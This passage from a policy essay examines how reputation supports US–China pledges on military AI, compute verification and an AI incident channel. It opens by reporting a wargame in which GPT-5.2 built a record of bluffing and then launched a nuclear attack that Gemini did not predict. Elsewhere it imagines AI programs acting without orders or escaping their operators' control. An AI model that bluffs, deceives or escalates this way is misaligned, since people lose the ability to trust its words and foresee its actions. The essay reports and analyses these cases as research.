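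In one game, a reputation for bluffing led Gemini to misjudge GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, and on the eighteenth turn it announced a major escalation and then held back. On the next turn, Gemini cited this gap between words and deeds and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. (Payne's main text says that GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war, while his footnotes say that it chose all-out war.) In Sartori's model, being ignored hurts a state because it wants its threats to deter, but a state planning a surprise attack may benefit from being ignored.

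Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran a much larger and more abstract experiment. Four small models played the prisoner's dilemma and three games with less conflict of interest, in 19,200 pairs, each playing ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each model sent its partner one sentence before every move. The models switched between their two possible moves 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them, and they cooperated more when they exchanged messages.

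Lorè and colleagues measured whether a model repeated its own last move, not whether it did what it had said, so their results don't show that the models kept promises. Some of the effect of the messages had little to do with their meaning. For Qwen, a partner's message reduced the expected switching by about 13 percentage points, and unrelated text reduced it by about 7. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching at least as much as the message did. The effect of a cooperative or selfish message did depend on what the partner had just done, so the models took some account of conduct. The experiment does not show whether they would have punished a partner whose words and actions differed.

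### How to test a secret breach

Of these experiments, the games give the best evidence of cause and effect, because players make real choices and earn real money. But the Princeton students earned only $18 to $30, and someone who keeps a promise when breaking it would gain a few dollars may break it for much more. Surveys can describe far larger stakes, but respondents lose nothing if they judge badly, and they are citizens, not officials. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to draw sharper inferences from a record because they are better informed. Cebul and colleagues found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but neither study surveyed actual policymakers.

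None of these experiments let a player break a promise secretly and have it discovered much later, as can happen with a restraint pledge. The surveys gave respondents the country's record, and players in the games quickly learned what others had done.

In one possible experiment, a player promises the others not to use a hidden option. In each round, the others either rely on the promise, which earns the promiser 10 points, or pay for protection. In one round, the promiser can secretly use the option for a fixed gain, which it keeps even if the others find out. Those who relied on a broken promise lose points, but they see their losses only when the session ends, because seeing them earlier would reveal the breach. A computer reveals the breach to everyone with some probability and after some delay. The game has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round, which gives the players a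 discount factor of 0.9.

If players refuse to rely on someone for ten rounds after catching them breaking a promise, V is 59. The conditions for a secret breach then give these predictions.

| What the computer reveals | Largest gain the promiser should resist | Offered 20 points | Offered 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every breach, at once | 59 | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Half of all breaches, at once | 29 | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
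| Every breach, eight rounds late | 25 | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| Half of all breaches, eight rounds late | 13 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The experiment would test the assumption that players take ten rounds to forgive a breach. If they forgave it after only two, V would be 17, and the promiser should take 20 points under every rule.

Some players in the promiser's role should make no promise but have the same hidden option, which would do the others the same harm. When the computer exposed their use of it, the others would have reason to resent the harm but not a lie. The penalty for dishonesty is the extra distrust that promise-breakers face than these players do. This comparison needs many more people than Tingley and Walter's 16 defenders. If 60 percent of players refused to rely on an exposed promise-breaker and 40 percent refused to rely on someone who had done the same without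 promising, researchers would need about 97 exposed players of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Two variations would bring the experiment closer to diplomacy. In one, a new player would take over the promiser's role after the breach but before the others discover it, to test whether they punish a successor for a predecessor's lie. In the other, the hidden option would offer a small chance of a prize that ends the game with the promiser far ahead, leaving the others no later round in which to punish the promiser.

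## State pledges on AI restraint

Neither the United States nor China has publicly promised to limit how powerful its AI becomes. Their promises so far concern how armed forces may use AI and how the two governments will warn each other about its dangers. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a state has broken one of these promises, but most are so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

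### What governments have said

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the first version, states were to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The version that other governments began to endorse that November omitted this provision. It lists ten measures, none of them legally binding. For example, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the military AI systems with the gravest consequences, and armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

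The clearest pledge dates from 16 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear strategy had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop". Biden left office two months after the meeting.

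Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and added "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses the term AI.

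*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new name. But the official Chinese accounts in English from September and November use "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about agreements that each government describes separately.

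Only the US has described the most important recent pledge. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from either government includes this pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention armed forces. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nine days later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*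 (2026).

### Could anyone break these pledges?

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in several ways in a single interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules. If a general ordered a battle and a drone then chose its own targets, the drone would break the first rule but comply with the third.

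"Involved" is just as vague. An officer who approves a target from a computer's list every 20 seconds is involved, though he may be adding very little. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige a person to approve each strike. China's proposed ban is also narrow. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China described the weapons it wanted to ban by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a promise not to use one would give up very little.

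The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons is much more precise, because a state that let a computer decide to launch would clearly break it. The pledge still leaves a grey area, since AI could sift the warning data and recommend a launch to a president who has ten minutes to decide.

Even a clear breach might stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, could be used to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to people who worked on it, a few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. Western experts described the system publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Before then, outsiders could not tell whether the last step depended on officers or on a machine.

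Perimeter also shows what a state might gain by breaking the 2024 pledge. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want to be able to retaliate without them. But this temptation is limited, because no government wants a faulty computer to start a nuclear war, and both parties could probably keep the pledge without considering their reputations. The situation resembles the arms race that Baliga and Sjöström model, in which talk works because nearly everyone prefers restraint.

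Governments have a stronger incentive to break a pledge of human control over conventional weapons than over nuclear ones. A drone that needs a human's approval to attack can't do so when the enemy jams its radio link, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Breaking the pledge would help most during a war, when a government cares least about whether the enemy will believe its next statement.

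| Pledge | Precise enough to break? | Who could see a breach, and how soon | What a breach could gain | What lost credibility would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 declaration on military AI | Hardly, since most measures depend on words like "appropriate" | Mainly the state's own armed forces | Cheaper testing, quicker use of new weapons | Little, as no rival relies on it |
| 2024 statement on nuclear use | Yes, for the final decision, but not for AI advice | Spies or defectors, perhaps after years | A surer retaliation | A great deal, since rivals would fear a war started by machine |
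| September 2026 incident channel | Not until both sides define an incident | The country that suffers the incident, after hours or months | Secrecy, and time to fix the problem | Disbelief when the state next reports an accident |
| November 2026 agreement on military decisions | Not until both sides publish one text | Almost nobody outside the state's armed forces | Faster attacks, and weapons that resist jamming | Little, since China has not confirmed the agreement in writing |

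The channel and the dialogue are promises to talk, not restraint pledges in the strict sense. A government breaks such a promise by staying silent, which the other side can easily see, but only if it already knows that something has happened.

### What monitoring could detect

Outsiders could check a pledge about very large computing projects far more easily than the other pledges. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show such a site during construction, perhaps a year or more before it opens, which gives other governments time to respond.

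Smaller projects are much harder to detect. If each H100 carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second, a site with 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that threshold. A site with 10,000 chips could do the same work in just under ten months, using only about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial buildings do. Because a smaller site takes longer, a government in a hurry will find it harder to hide its work.

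That protection weakens as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a project that needed 100,000 chips would need only 12,500 two years later. A pledge that set a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each year, so its parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

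Satellite images also cannot show what a site is computing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A country with large commercial data centres could break a promise not to train a certain kind of model within days, without building anything.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues looked for ways to close this gap for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They describe six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large projects this way, but that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested. Ben Harack and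 colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would first need heavy investment in equipment.

| Subject of a pledge | What outsiders can do now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Find them through satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales | Reliable ways to find many small or disguised sites |
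| Training runs | Visit a site by consent, interview staff, hear from whistleblowers | Devices that confirm what chips are computing without exposing secrets |
| A model's behaviour | Test a copy that its owner hands over | Proof that the owner uses that same copy, and that the tests missed nothing serious |
| Military use | Watch exercises, read doctrine, recruit spies | Any dependable way to tell whether a person or a program made a decision |

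The bottom two rows may remain difficult to verify even with better sensors. An owner can copy software perfectly, store it on a small disk, and retrain a model after an inspector has tested it. A drone that requires permission to fire looks the same from outside as one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update just before a war.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat can choose how to cheat. Suppose a state has promised not to train models above a certain size, and inspectors would catch 90 percent of breaches at declared sites and 60 percent at a large secret site, but only 20 percent if the state spread the work over small sites or rented chips abroad. The average is 57 percent, but a state that meant to cheat would use small sites or rented chips, so its chance of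 being caught would be 20 percent.

Under the earlier condition for a secret breach, with a V of 59, the state would resist gains of only up to 12 because the chance of detection at its small sites is 20 percent. The inspectors at its declared sites could on their own deter gains of up to 53, but improving them would make no difference. Raising the chance of detection at the small sites to 40 percent would double the gain the state would resist.

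Several checks on the same kind of cheating are more likely to catch it than one. If three independent checks each have a 40 percent chance of finding a secret site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. So it makes sense to use many overlapping methods where detection is poor.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. American officials are trying to deny China the computing power rather than verify a promise about it, but a verified agreement would also have to account for chips rented abroad.

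States have made promises about military conduct, which is hardest for outsiders to observe, but none about large computing sites, which are easiest. One reason may be that states would have to give something up to limit computing. The American government has also been openly hostile to international controls. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

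### Believing the other side about an accident

An incident channel depends on honesty more directly than the other promises do. In a November speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the wider AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. If an AI program broke into another country's computers without anyone having ordered it to, the country where it originated would want to explain this quickly, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

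Suppose an AI program running in one country shuts down part of a second country's electricity grid. Officials in the second country think there is a 20 percent chance that the shutdown was deliberate, and they will retaliate unless that falls to 10 percent or less. The first country's government then calls and says it was an accident.

If a deliberate attacker would always claim an accident, the call leaves the officials' estimate that the attack was deliberate at 20 percent, and they retaliate. If a deliberate attacker would claim an accident only half the time, the estimate falls to 11 percent, which is still high enough for them to retaliate. The call prevents retaliation only if a deliberate attacker would make that claim less than about 44 percent of the time. If the attacker would make it 20 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 5 percent.

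An attacker has an obvious reason to lie and call its attack an accident. In Sartori's theory, it would hold back from lying for fear that nobody would believe it after a real accident, when the danger of war is just as great. This is one of the few uses of AI diplomacy in which a government would badly need others to believe it later, so credibility could be very valuable.

In 2023 the United States faced a similar question that did not involve AI. That February, a Chinese balloon drifted across the country, and China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon and had it shot down. Months later, General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, said that winds had probably carried it off course and that it had not gathered intelligence over the United States. China's account seems to have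 been false about the balloon's purpose but may have been true about its route. At the time, American officials had no reason to judge the two claims separately. After the balloon came down, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined.

A government that reports an escaped program could also use the channel to send information the other side can check, such as the program's code, the addresses it is using and instructions for stopping it. Such a warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a deliberate attacker would weaken its own attack by helping its target defend itself. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, US and Chinese officials discussed such early warnings in New York before the September summit.

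Governments still have to agree on which incidents should prompt a call. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. As Stan observed, the White House fact sheet of September 2026 does not define an incident. American negotiators had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, which is only slightly more specific. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

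Honest reporting is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A government knows where its warheads are, but private companies run most advanced AI systems, and a company that has lost control of one may try to hide this from its own government. Officials could then pass on a false account in good faith. If the other side treated that account as a lie, it would punish an honest government for what the company hid, as could also happen after a false accusation.

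Reporting incidents is also embarrassing. A government that reports many may look careless beside a rival that has just as many but reports none. Morris's model of the adviser who keeps quiet to protect her reputation fits this case well. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing to report small incidents routinely, so that a single report would not stand out.

### What each side says about the other

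American officials complain mostly about theft and hostile conduct. In a spring 2026 White House memo, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that American companies' lead was the best defence. Ten days earlier, he had urged Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), Heritage Foundation analysts expected future dealings with China to consist partly of "testing commitments".

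Suspicion of Chinese promises goes back to Xi's 2015 statements on the Spratly Islands and commercial hacking. An American official who believes China broke those promises is likely to distrust its pledges on AI too. The hacking agreement is the closer comparison because it also concerned software.

Chinese officials and commentators also complain, though more about American motives than American honesty. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks achieved, and the chip restrictions of 16 November fit that expectation.

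The United States and China have accused each other of breaking an agreement that touched on AI, though it was not a restraint pledge. In May 2025 they agreed in Geneva to suspend most of the tariffs in their trade war. Later that month Trump said China had "totally violated" the deal. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States had undermined it, partly by warning companies against using AI chips made by the Chinese firm Huawei. Less than two weeks after Trump's accusation, negotiators met in London and agreed on how to restore the truce. Neither side behaved as Sartori's model predicts, since each accepted the other's word again soon after accusing it of bad faith. They may have done so because each could see whether the other was cutting tariffs or shipping goods.

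Some Chinese experts are more hopeful. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level talks as an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders can make it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Specialists whom Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted after the summit were more cautious, writing of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

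### Do states value honesty enough to forgo bluffing?

There are good reasons to think that the United States and China could lose a lot by lying to each other about AI. They have dealt with each other for decades and expect to continue. Their September summit alone covered tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, drug-making chemicals, Iran's nuclear programme and communication between their armed forces. If a lie about AI made the other side doubt statements on all these subjects, it would do the liar serious harm. In the earlier estimates, disbelief limited to a quarter of a state's dealings does it only a quarter as much harm as disbelief that covers all of them.

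Each government also has frequent chances to respond if it catches the other lying. The leaders extended their trade truce in September by only two months, so either government could have refused the next extension within weeks. Governments can already detect large computing sites well, and the methods that Baker and colleagues describe could also reveal what the chips are doing.

When two states deal with each other on many issues, a state caught lying has more to lose in theory, but the other side can also be less willing to punish it. A government that wants a tariff deal, or help with Iran, may prefer not to make a public scandal of a broken AI pledge. Similarly, the United States signed an arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1991 despite knowing of its biological weapons programme.

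A reputation for honesty may not be enough to make pledges of AI restraint credible, because a state could gain so much by breaking them. Trump has said that the main thing in AI is to beat China, and in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent also treats that lead as a defence. A government that thinks this way would value a secret AI programme far more than winning a dispute over an island or a tariff. Patell and Guest argue that a state that gained a decisive advantage might also care much less about its reputation afterwards.

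Vague wording makes the problem worse, because a government doesn't lose its reputation for honesty over a promise it can plausibly claim to have kept. Both governments seem content with such promises. If either wanted others to hold it to the Shenzhen agreement, it could publish a definition of "major" and "involved", even without the other's consent. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

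Low trust is perhaps the most serious obstacle, because a state that others already disbelieve has little credibility to lose. If a government's rival already discounts most of what it says, being believed might be worth only 3 a year to that government, instead of the 10 assumed earlier. It would then lose about 18, instead of 59, from ten years of complete disbelief. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, it would resist cheating only for gains of up to about 3.5.

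Trust that low could still grow through the incident channel, because the other country can partly check what each report describes and small AI incidents are likely to be common. Suppose one government thinks the other is equally likely to always report truthfully or to be an opportunist that lies in 30 percent of its reports and is caught in half of those lies. After ten reports with no lie exposed, the first government would put the chance that the other is truthful at about 84 percent.

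This estimate assumes that an opportunist lies as often about small incidents as about large ones. Sobel's ill-disposed speaker would instead report every small accident accurately, so that the other side would believe a false report when it mattered. A long record of truthful reports about minor faults would be better evidence that a government's reporting system works than that its leaders would tell the truth about an attack.
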